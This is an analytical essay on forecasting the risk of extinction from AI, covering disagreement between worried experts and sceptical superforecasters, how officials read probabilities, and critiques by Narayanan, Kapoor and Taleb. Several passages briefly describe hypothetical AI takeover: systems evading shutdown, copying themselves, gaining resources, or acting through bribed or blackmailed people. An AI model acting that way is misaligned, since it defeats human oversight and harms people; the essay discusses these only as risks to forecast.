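Much faster growth mattered to the worried group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the median sceptic. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Those who would lower it reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was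 producing so much wealth. Karger and colleagues treated fast growth as a sign of danger in their 2022 illustration of a conditional tree, whereas these eight participants would take it as a sign of safety.

The estimates were also unstable. Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The worried group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When participants spent about an hour on a similar version of the question, it was 17%, below their estimate without any incidents. With so few participants, the researchers could not reliably rank most of the cruxes. They also did not ask how people would react if several alarming events happened together, which might shift opinion more than any one of them.

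### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human wellbeing falling below 4 on a scale of 10. The next table divides the thousand-year risk by period, using each group's medians.

| At least one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
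| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' estimate of 7.6% for this century is about 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

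Sceptics and worried participants both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that systems might run out of useful training data. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%. The worried group replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act without robots, through computer networks or people it had bribed or blackmailed.

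The sharpest disagreement was about what AI systems would try to do. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. For a large fall in wellbeing caused by misuse, the sceptics were more pessimistic, at 4% against 2%. Sceptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI system might have would call for killing everyone, and that violence and deception have drawbacks. Worried participants argued that people use land, energy and materials that a system could want for almost any purpose, so it might kill people even if it was indifferent to them.

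Agreement about the next thousand years doesn't make the shared figure reliable, because no one has shown skill at forecasting that far ahead. The sceptics' medians for the three periods also add up to about 40%, although their direct answer implies 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but the difference shows how rough these numbers are.

### Where the groups started from

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises Karger's view of the deeper differences. Sceptics tend to expect gradual change and to think the world can withstand shocks, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts. The two sides also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

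In the 2023 project, both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The worried group found it more extraordinary that people could live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves, given how many large mammals disappeared after humans arrived. Each side could cite precedents. The sceptics mentioned the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, when few serious problems occurred.

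Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One pointed out that if worried people trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is strong evidence against it.

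That reply would be more convincing if the sceptics' forecasting records covered comparable questions. Researchers could settle the narrower point by giving the same people multi-step arguments on other subjects and seeing who finds them persuasive.

### Why success on ordinary questions may not carry over

Discussion and training help with ordinary forecasts. In the geopolitical tournaments that made superforecasters well known, forecasters who took a short course in probability or worked in teams were more accurate than those who did neither. They also found out fairly soon whether they were right. In one long-running competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. If discussion leads a team to a wrong forecast about 2100, the team won't find out that soon.

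Forecasting courses usually teach people to start with a base rate, but the two sides in 2023 disagreed about which base rate applied. Discussion within a team does not guarantee accuracy even on questions that resolve quickly. Some teams badly underestimated COVID-19 deaths in 2020. If the sceptics and the worried group had compromised on 5%, nobody would know whether that was more accurate than either 0.12% or 20%.

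### Poor reasoning or different priors

Some of the 2023 results support the view that the deadlock reflects a failure of reasoning. One estimate fell from 37% to 17% when people spent an hour on the question instead of ten minutes, so the higher figure was probably not carefully thought out. Members of the worried group generally said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet a few cut theirs sharply when politicians began to pay attention to the subject.

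But people who reason perfectly can still disagree widely. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior and reason by Bayes' rule cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. His proof doesn't cover people who start from different priors, as these groups apparently did. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a worried participant at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by three, so the sceptic moves to 0.3% and the worried participant to 50%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap has doubled from about 25 points to 50. After seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength, the sceptic would be at 69% and the worried participant at 99.9%.

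A few weeks of discussion provide far less evidence than that. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants started with different priors and learned little about the future of AI from talking and reading comments. This is probably the main reason the gap lasted. But learning that thoughtful people disagree with you is itself evidence, and participants mostly gave it little weight, so this explanation does not fully defend either side. They may have had good reasons to distrust their opponents' judgement, but people protecting a favourite belief would have behaved the same way.

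The two accounts predict different responses when most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030. If scarce evidence is the problem, participants should change their estimates roughly as they said they would. For example, if evaluators have not found that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, the median worried participant's estimate should fall from 25% to about 23%. If evaluators have found this, the median sceptic's estimate should be ten times as high as in 2023. If participants instead explain away whatever happened, Karger and colleagues would have better evidence of confirmation-seeking than the XPT could provide.

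## How do policymakers read and use probabilities?

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk spent a median of 80 hours on the project. An official who receives their forecasts may have only a few minutes to read them, so how she interprets them depends heavily on her own feel for uncertainty and on how the probability is presented.

### How well security officials judge uncertainty

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 mid-career military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts.

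The officials were badly overconfident. Statements that they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements that they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did have relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were more often true, but they overstated their certainty so much that they scored worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. The average official's Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, was 0.28, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. In one of the same surveys, 775 people from outside government were about equally overconfident.

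Friedman also found that officials tended to give a higher probability to whichever statement the question proposed. He asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so being the statement in the question added about five percentage points on average. If a question about extinction raised an official's estimate by even one percentage point, a fifth of that effect, the increase would be as large as the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 1%.

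A random subset of officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, although they still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment couldn't measure how long the improvement lasts.

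Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution, and Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. This makes sense for his paired questions, where one of the two statements is always true. It would be bad advice about extinction, because it would raise a 1-in-100 estimate toward 40%. For rare events, being less certain might mean moving from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The two-minute lesson did not teach officials to make that kind of adjustment, and those who applied it to existential risk could become less accurate.

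Friedman acknowledges that these surveys measure first impressions. Studies of what officials write at work give a more mixed picture. One analysis he cites, of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East, found that the analysts were underconfident. Another, of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates, found early overconfidence but later improvement. Intelligence analysts have time to think and colleagues who check their drafts. A minister reacting to a number in a meeting lacks both, and so probably responds more like the people surveyed.

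### What "a fair chance" means

Officials often receive probabilities as words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written report, the chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The person who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

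Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had come across the same problem a decade earlier. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed fixed meanings for a short list of terms, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain".

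Intelligence agencies now use standard scales of probability terms, but not always consistently. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes a 2015 memorandum in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency used 34 different terms for likelihood and told analysts not to express it in percentages. Readers may also ignore the official definitions and interpret the terms in their own way. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how people interpret the terms. People understood these scales better than those then used by the US National Intelligence Council, UK Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

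Statements of confidence also confuse readers. In principle, probability is the chance that a claim is true, and confidence describes how good the evidence is. For example, we can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that the main judgements in a 2017 US report on Russian election interference gave confidence levels and none of the report's own probability terms, so readers had to infer the probabilities from the confidence levels. This could be a serious mistake with existential risk. An analyst who gives extinction a 0.4% chance "with low confidence" means that the evidence is weak and the true risk could be much higher or lower, but a busy reader may think she means the risk is even smaller.

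### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Agencies have reasons for preferring words to numerical probabilities. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that worry is justified, a minister who sees "65%" will think she knows more than she does and act too readily.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 407 national security officials, most of them US officers of about colonel's rank, and a separate online sample of the public. Participants read fictional plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to a local army. Some saw the chances in words and others in numbers, and all rated their support for the plan on a seven-point scale.

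Numbers did not make officials or the public more willing to act. Members of the public who saw numbers were less supportive, by an average of 0.45 points. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. In the main sample of 208 officials, support across all the plans was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, which could easily be due to chance. Another 199 officials read only one version of the hostage plan, and numbers lowered their support substantially, from 5.33 to 4.52. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information. The main sample reacted similarly to that version, so the evidence for caution among officials depends largely on that one scenario.

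That story may show why numbers can matter. It was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at the suspected location and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could rescue them if they were. Multiplying these gives a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". Readers can't do this calculation if they are given only the words. The same difficulty would arise with any argument about existential risk that depends on several things going wrong in turn.

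Using numbers did make officials less accurate when they had to make estimates themselves. In another part of the study, officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose among seven verbal terms, because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was 6 to 11% under other ways of converting the words to numbers, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half of officials. The verbal scale seems to have kept weaker forecasters from giving overconfident answers. Its lowest term covered everything from 0 to 14%, so officials who wrongly thought something was almost impossible had no way to express that. Nor could anyone use such a scale to report a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction.

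Leaders who receive probability estimates still have to decide what to do when the estimates conflict. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation". Averaging works well enough when estimates are near 50%, but for very small probabilities the result can depend heavily on the method. For extinction from AI by 2100, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% have an ordinary average of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1%. The first figure is more than 50% higher than the second, so an adviser who reports only one of them hides the effect of the averaging method as well as the disagreement between the two groups.

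### How much accuracy rounding loses

If forecasters can't really tell 62% from 68%, governments lose nothing by writing "likely" for both. Friedman, Baker and colleagues checked this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers were not officials. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a verbal category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the median increase in error:

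| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms, US scale of 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven terms of equal width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, likely or unlikely | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding did the most damage to the most valuable forecasts. The 2015 US scale worked much better for superforecasters than the scale with equally wide categories, mainly because its top and bottom categories are narrower.

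Whether precision helped at low probabilities depended on the forecaster. Among forecasts between 0 and 14%, rounding to the equal-width scale made the superforecasters' median log score 55% worse but improved the median for forecasters as a whole by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters probably said 0 or 1% too readily, so rounding those forecasts up to about 7% improved their scores. This supports keeping exact figures from people with good records and being suspicious of very low ones from everyone else.

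The study can't show that anyone can tell 0.4% from 0.04%. The finest scale it discusses has steps of one percentage point, and participants forecast events that were, on average, 76 days away.

### What happens to risks far below 1%

The lowest category on the 2015 US scale, "remote", covers 1 to 5%. The scale has no separate term for smaller risks, so "remote" describes them by default. On the UK's intelligence yardstick, "remote chance" covers about 0 to 5%. Kent's lowest term above "impossible" was "almost certainly not", which he put at 7%, give or take five points.

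All of the following XPT estimates would therefore be "remote" on the current scales. The last column multiplies each probability by a population of eight billion.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, AI specialists | 3% | 240 million |
| From AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million |
| From nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.074% | 6 million |
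| From engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| From natural causes other than pathogens, superforecasters | 0.0043% | 340,000 |

The largest estimate is about 700 times the smallest, so calling all five dangers "remote" would not help a reader decide which deserves more money. A reader who took the word to mean 3%, the middle of the US category, would greatly overestimate the natural dangers, while one who took it to mean "too unlikely to matter" would dismiss all five.

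A government could add terms for probabilities such as one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. But people have no everyday sense of how such terms would differ, so officials would have to memorise them. It would be simpler to print the number beside the word, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recommend for foreign policy in general. Forecasters' answers change with the format too, so the adviser should say how the organisers asked for the estimate.

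### National risk assessments

Governments record many kinds of danger in national risk assessments, which use their own scales. In the 2023 edition of the UK government's National Risk Register, officials placed each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. They judged likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. The lowest level of likelihood is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%. When impact is measured in deaths, the highest level begins at about 1,000 in the UK.

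Such a grid can put very different risks in the same box. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If the risk were constant from 2022, these estimates would become 0.195% and 0.024% for any five-year period, both in the lowest likelihood level, which is below 0.2%. The two groups would produce the same entry, although their estimates differ eightfold and they have argued about the difference for months. Both groups thought the risk would be lowest in the early years, so their near-term forecasts would be even further below 0.2%. On the impact axis, the death of everyone in the country shares a level with an accident that kills 1,500 people.

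The register can also exclude the worst outcomes before anyone assigns them a probability, because officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, one that is severe but still plausible enough to plan for. The 2023 edition's pandemic scenario has up to 840,000 deaths in the UK, a little over 1% of the population. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, would be about eight times as deadly. The register's approach is sensible for emergency planning, since hospitals and local councils need a scenario they can prepare for, but it means a minister can't use the register to compare the worst things that could happen.

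Congress took a different approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The assessment must include separate expert estimates of likelihood and consequences, and it must list even very unlikely threats. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in 2024. If the annual risk is constant, the AI specialists' estimate becomes 1.2% over 30 years and the superforecasters' becomes 0.15%, so a reader can at least see that they differ.

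Karger and colleagues suggest judging how far ahead a government should look by multiplying a forecast's accuracy, which falls with distance, by a measure of how much time it leaves for action, which rises with distance. A perfect forecast that a solar storm will strike tomorrow comes too late to be useful, and a wild guess about 2100 is too unreliable. On their assumptions, forecasts are most useful 5 to 10 years ahead with ordinary scoring and 20 to 40 years ahead with reciprocal scoring. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a five-year register and a 30-year assessment could complement each other. Governments could also make up for poor long-range forecasts by revising their policies as new short-range ones arrive.

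### How officials respond to new evidence

A forecast can only affect policy if it changes what an official believes. The best experiments on how officials change their beliefs concern social programmes, where researchers can compare people's reactions with ideal reasoning. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or employees of aid agencies.

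Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results from hypothetical studies and then estimated again. According to Bayes' rule, a person's new estimate should be

New estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of three percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study reports a gain of five points. If the study's variance is also 1, k, the weight she should give the study, is 0.5, and she should raise her estimate to four points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 9, k is 0.1 and she should raise her estimate only to 3.2 points.

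Vivalt and Coville found that participants paid too little attention to the precision of study results. Participants also updated their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Together, these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, and to give a range of likely effects that is 31% too narrow. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Their updating was not significantly more biased than that of other participants.

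Ignoring the precision of estimates would be a bigger problem with existential risk, because the estimates are so uncertain. An official who ignores the range around a number might react as strongly to one person's guess as to the median forecast from a long tournament. If officials also prefer good news about dangers, they will respond more to a falling estimate than to a rising one. The experiment doesn't show that they have this preference, because it concerned the benefits of programmes people hoped would work.

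Participants came closer to ideal reasoning when Vivalt and Coville showed them the number of people in a study instead of a confidence interval. Giving officials the number of people behind a forecast, however, could easily make them take it for firmer evidence than it is. A trial with 8,000 pupils is more precise than one with 80, but 88 superforecasters who share the same habits of thought may all be wrong together.

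*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs after learning them. The mayors valued large studies more, as did the US education officials surveyed by Nakajima (2021). Those officials also preferred research from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Existential-risk forecasts can't offer evidence from a similar place, because no comparable civilisation has been through the same danger.

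Policymakers care a great deal about who delivers the evidence. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes. They would accept an estimated effect on enrolment that was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the entire effect of most programmes. By analogy, a minister may be more influenced by whether her own chief scientist takes a forecast seriously than by whether the forecast is 0.4% or 3%. Forecasters who want officials to use their numbers may therefore need to convince the advisers first.

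### Should forecasters report higher numbers to get attention?

Suppose policymakers ignore any risk to a billion lives unless its probability is above 1%. Karger and colleagues call such a cutoff a "noticeability threshold", and use 1% only as an illustration. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.4% then has a motive to say 2%. She can argue that underestimating such a danger is far worse than overestimating it, and that an honest forecast won't save anyone if nobody reads it.

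Karger and colleagues reply that researchers should teach policymakers to take small probabilities seriously rather than adjust the forecasts. They want to keep accurate forecasting separate from advocacy. As with scoring rules, they would leave it to policymakers to account for one kind of error being worse than the other.

Policymakers can easily account for how severe a catastrophe would be. If it would do 10,000 times as much harm as it costs to prevent, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. An estimate of 0.4% is 40 times that, so nobody needs to inflate it. A 1% threshold for action is flawed because it ignores severity. It also makes little sense without a specified period. A yearly risk of 0.02% is far below 1%, but over 75 years it adds up to about 1.5%.

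Inflated numbers also distort comparisons between dangers. If specialists in one field report five times what they believe and those in another report honestly, the government will spend too much on the first field's danger and too little on the other's. Once officials find out, they may divide every estimate by five. They would then read an honest forecaster's 0.4% as 0.08%, and the forecaster would have to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

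The case for exaggeration is stronger if education fails. Officials' habits are hard to change, and a forecaster who thinks disaster may be a few years away could decide that her credibility in 2040 matters little. But she would be relying on her own unverified estimate to justify misleading the people who have to act on it, and someone with the opposite politics could use the same reasoning to understate the risk. Karger and colleagues have the better argument. Forecasters can still make an honest number harder to overlook by giving the probability for a longer period or stating the expected deaths beside it.

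Deliberate exaggeration is hard to detect. Karger and colleagues predict that people who think a threat is imminent will be the most willing to overestimate it and to adopt scoring rules that penalise underestimates more heavily. They also predict that these people will insist their high numbers are sincere. Someone who sincerely believed a high number would say the same, so a denial doesn't show whether a person is exaggerating. Organisers can instead test whether values are influencing estimates. For example, they might ask a panel how many lives a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system would save, describing it to some members as an existing programme and to others as a new proposal. The description should not affect the number of lives. If the two groups' estimates differ, some members are probably letting a preference for the status quo influence their answers.

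### A trial with policymakers

Karger and colleagues also proposed a randomised trial to test forecasts on policymakers. Some would see forecasts arranged in conditional trees, with evidence ratios that varied from tree to tree, and others would see assorted questions from public forecasting websites. The researchers hypothesise that policymakers will change their views faster when the tree's questions are more informative.

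How quickly a policymaker changes her mind is a doubtful measure of success, because a persuasive tree that leaves out the main danger could also change it quickly. A trial could also check whether officials respond to the size of a risk. The organisers could tell one group that a danger has a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, tell another group 3%, and ask both how much of a fixed budget they would spend on it. If the two groups chose similar amounts, a more accurate forecast would make little difference to their decisions.

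## Are these probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

An official can sensibly spend ten times as much on a risk estimated to be ten times as large only if both estimates are reliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers with ties to Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are unreliable. They republished the essay in October 2026, when talk of p(doom) had spread to politicians and the press.

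Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI should not drive costly policies. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to how often similar events have happened, to a model of how this one would come about, or to her own track record. They think none of these is good enough for extinction from AI. They add that before governments restrict citizens' freedom, they owe them reasons that citizens can examine.

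They do not object to forecasting in general. In the preface to the 2026 version, they say it is good to be quantitative about forecasts and mention that Narayanan advises the LEAP survey. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check.

### Similar events and causal models

A reference class is the set of past events a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. An insurer might use all drivers in a city, or only those of the same age with the same car. The choice always involves some intuition, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it matters more for more unusual events. Two reasonable sets of drivers might give accident risks that differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency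 conversions. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good causal model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of when computers will perform as many calculations as a human brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the result.

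*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus employee, objects that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either. It cites the nuclear specialist James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today to forecasting a modern US election from the results before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it makes people ask questions such as how a Ukrainian attack on Crimea would change the danger.

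That defence shows that a forecast without a reference class can be useful, but not that any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is close to the truth. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, so even the middle half of the group covered an almost fiftyfold range.

### A forecaster's record

An excellent record of predicting elections would not make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year believable. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of predictions about AI risk. The XPT results have so far given them no reason to change their minds, since participants' short-run accuracy had no detectable link with their estimates of long-run risk.

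Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument. Suppose two forecasters know the correct probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the correct probability, while the other never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overstating rare dangers.

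These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions obscure the difference in skill. In a tournament, both would answer the same questions, and their scores would differ only on events below 1%. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough with the log rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event below 1%. Both numbers are far larger than the 38 questions the XPT has resolved, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about existing records. But researchers could detect the habit in fields where many independent rare events resolve quickly.

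The essay also lists reasons why estimates may be too high, such as that worried people tend to join the field. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why estimates may be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but an official who wants to know the size of the risk has to consider errors in both directions. For instance, superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which could make their estimates of the danger too low.

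### Is a judgement without numbers any better?

A government that declines to use a probability still has to decide what to spend. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) argues that nobody can prepare for every imaginable threat, so any set of priorities rests on implicit probabilities. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about decisions such as whether to reduce nuclear stockpiles, where people act on their beliefs about one-off events whether or not they write those beliefs down.

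Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on such beliefs when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The Metaculus employee asks by how much, and a reader who commented on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Both questions are fair, because leaving out the number does not make their judgement more reliable.

However, a priority usually implies only a rough range of probabilities. A government that tracks asteroids but does not prepare for an alien invasion must think asteroids are the more likely danger or the easier one to deal with. It does not need to decide whether the chance of an impact is 0.4% or 3%. The argument from implicit probabilities therefore supports stating a range, but not trusting any single figure within it.

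Giving probabilities as numbers also lets people see disagreements and mistakes that words would hide. The Metaculus employee imagines one person who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and another who gives it 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise his estimate only to 10.2%. The first person's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The employee does not mention this inconsistency, but readers can work it out from the figures, which they couldn't do if both people had said only that an attack would concern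 them.

Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same period, the press published articles saying that Russia probably or certainly would not invade. This example supports forecasting on questions that resolve within weeks, a use of forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

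*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends these numbers, but only as a way to start a conversation. Asking for someone's estimate shows roughly where they stand and leads naturally to asking why. The post puts the chance of doom at about 80%, although its author admits being poorly calibrated and worries that people copy the numbers around them. It also treats an answer below 1% as a sign that someone probably doesn't know the arguments. This is a bad test, because the XPT's superforecasters had a median of 0.38% after months of discussing those arguments. The test also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that p(doom) has become a way to signal group membership.

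These replies show that officials who refuse to use numbers will rely on judgements that are at least as uncertain and harder to criticise, but they do not show that either 3% or 0.38% is correct to within a factor of ten.

### What governments owe their citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Justification matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. A ban on releasing AI models for public download, for example, would hurt the companies and researchers who use them, and they could fairly ask what evidence made the ban necessary. Citing a forecast of 3% risk would be a poor answer if the forecasters could not explain the figure.

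Even without a validated model, a government can give people reasons they can examine by publishing the range of estimates, the arguments behind them and the evidence that would change its policy. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters for much the same thing, and they praise the XPT for its openness. Their objection is much stronger against surveys that publish an average without any reasoning.

The principle can also support restrictions. If a company's work might kill people who never agreed to it, they too could demand reasons they can examine. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which makes sense only if unrestricted development is the neutral option. Whether it is neutral is probably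 the deepest disagreement in the debate, and forecasts cannot settle it.

The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that meets only the first condition could be inadequate if the specialists are right.

### Robustness instead of estimation

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, also distrusts these forecasts but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. They give the example of a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill, and who should leave the plane before it takes off without waiting for better data. They add that the Dutch build their dykes to withstand extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record,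 because the average level is no guide to safety.

The mathematical part of the case concerns how bad an event would be. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold K as

Expected loss = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, integrated from K to infinity

where P(x) is the chance that the loss exceeds x. A yes-or-no question asks only for P(K). Suppose there is a 5% chance that a war will kill more than a million people, and that the chance of a death toll above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 3, wars above the threshold kill 1.5 million people on average, and the expected loss is 75,000 deaths. If α is 1.1, they kill 11 million on average and the expected loss is 550,000. Two forecasters could agree on the 5% and still disagree sevenfold about the danger. This is why Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences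 between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives little weight to good records on yes-or-no questions.

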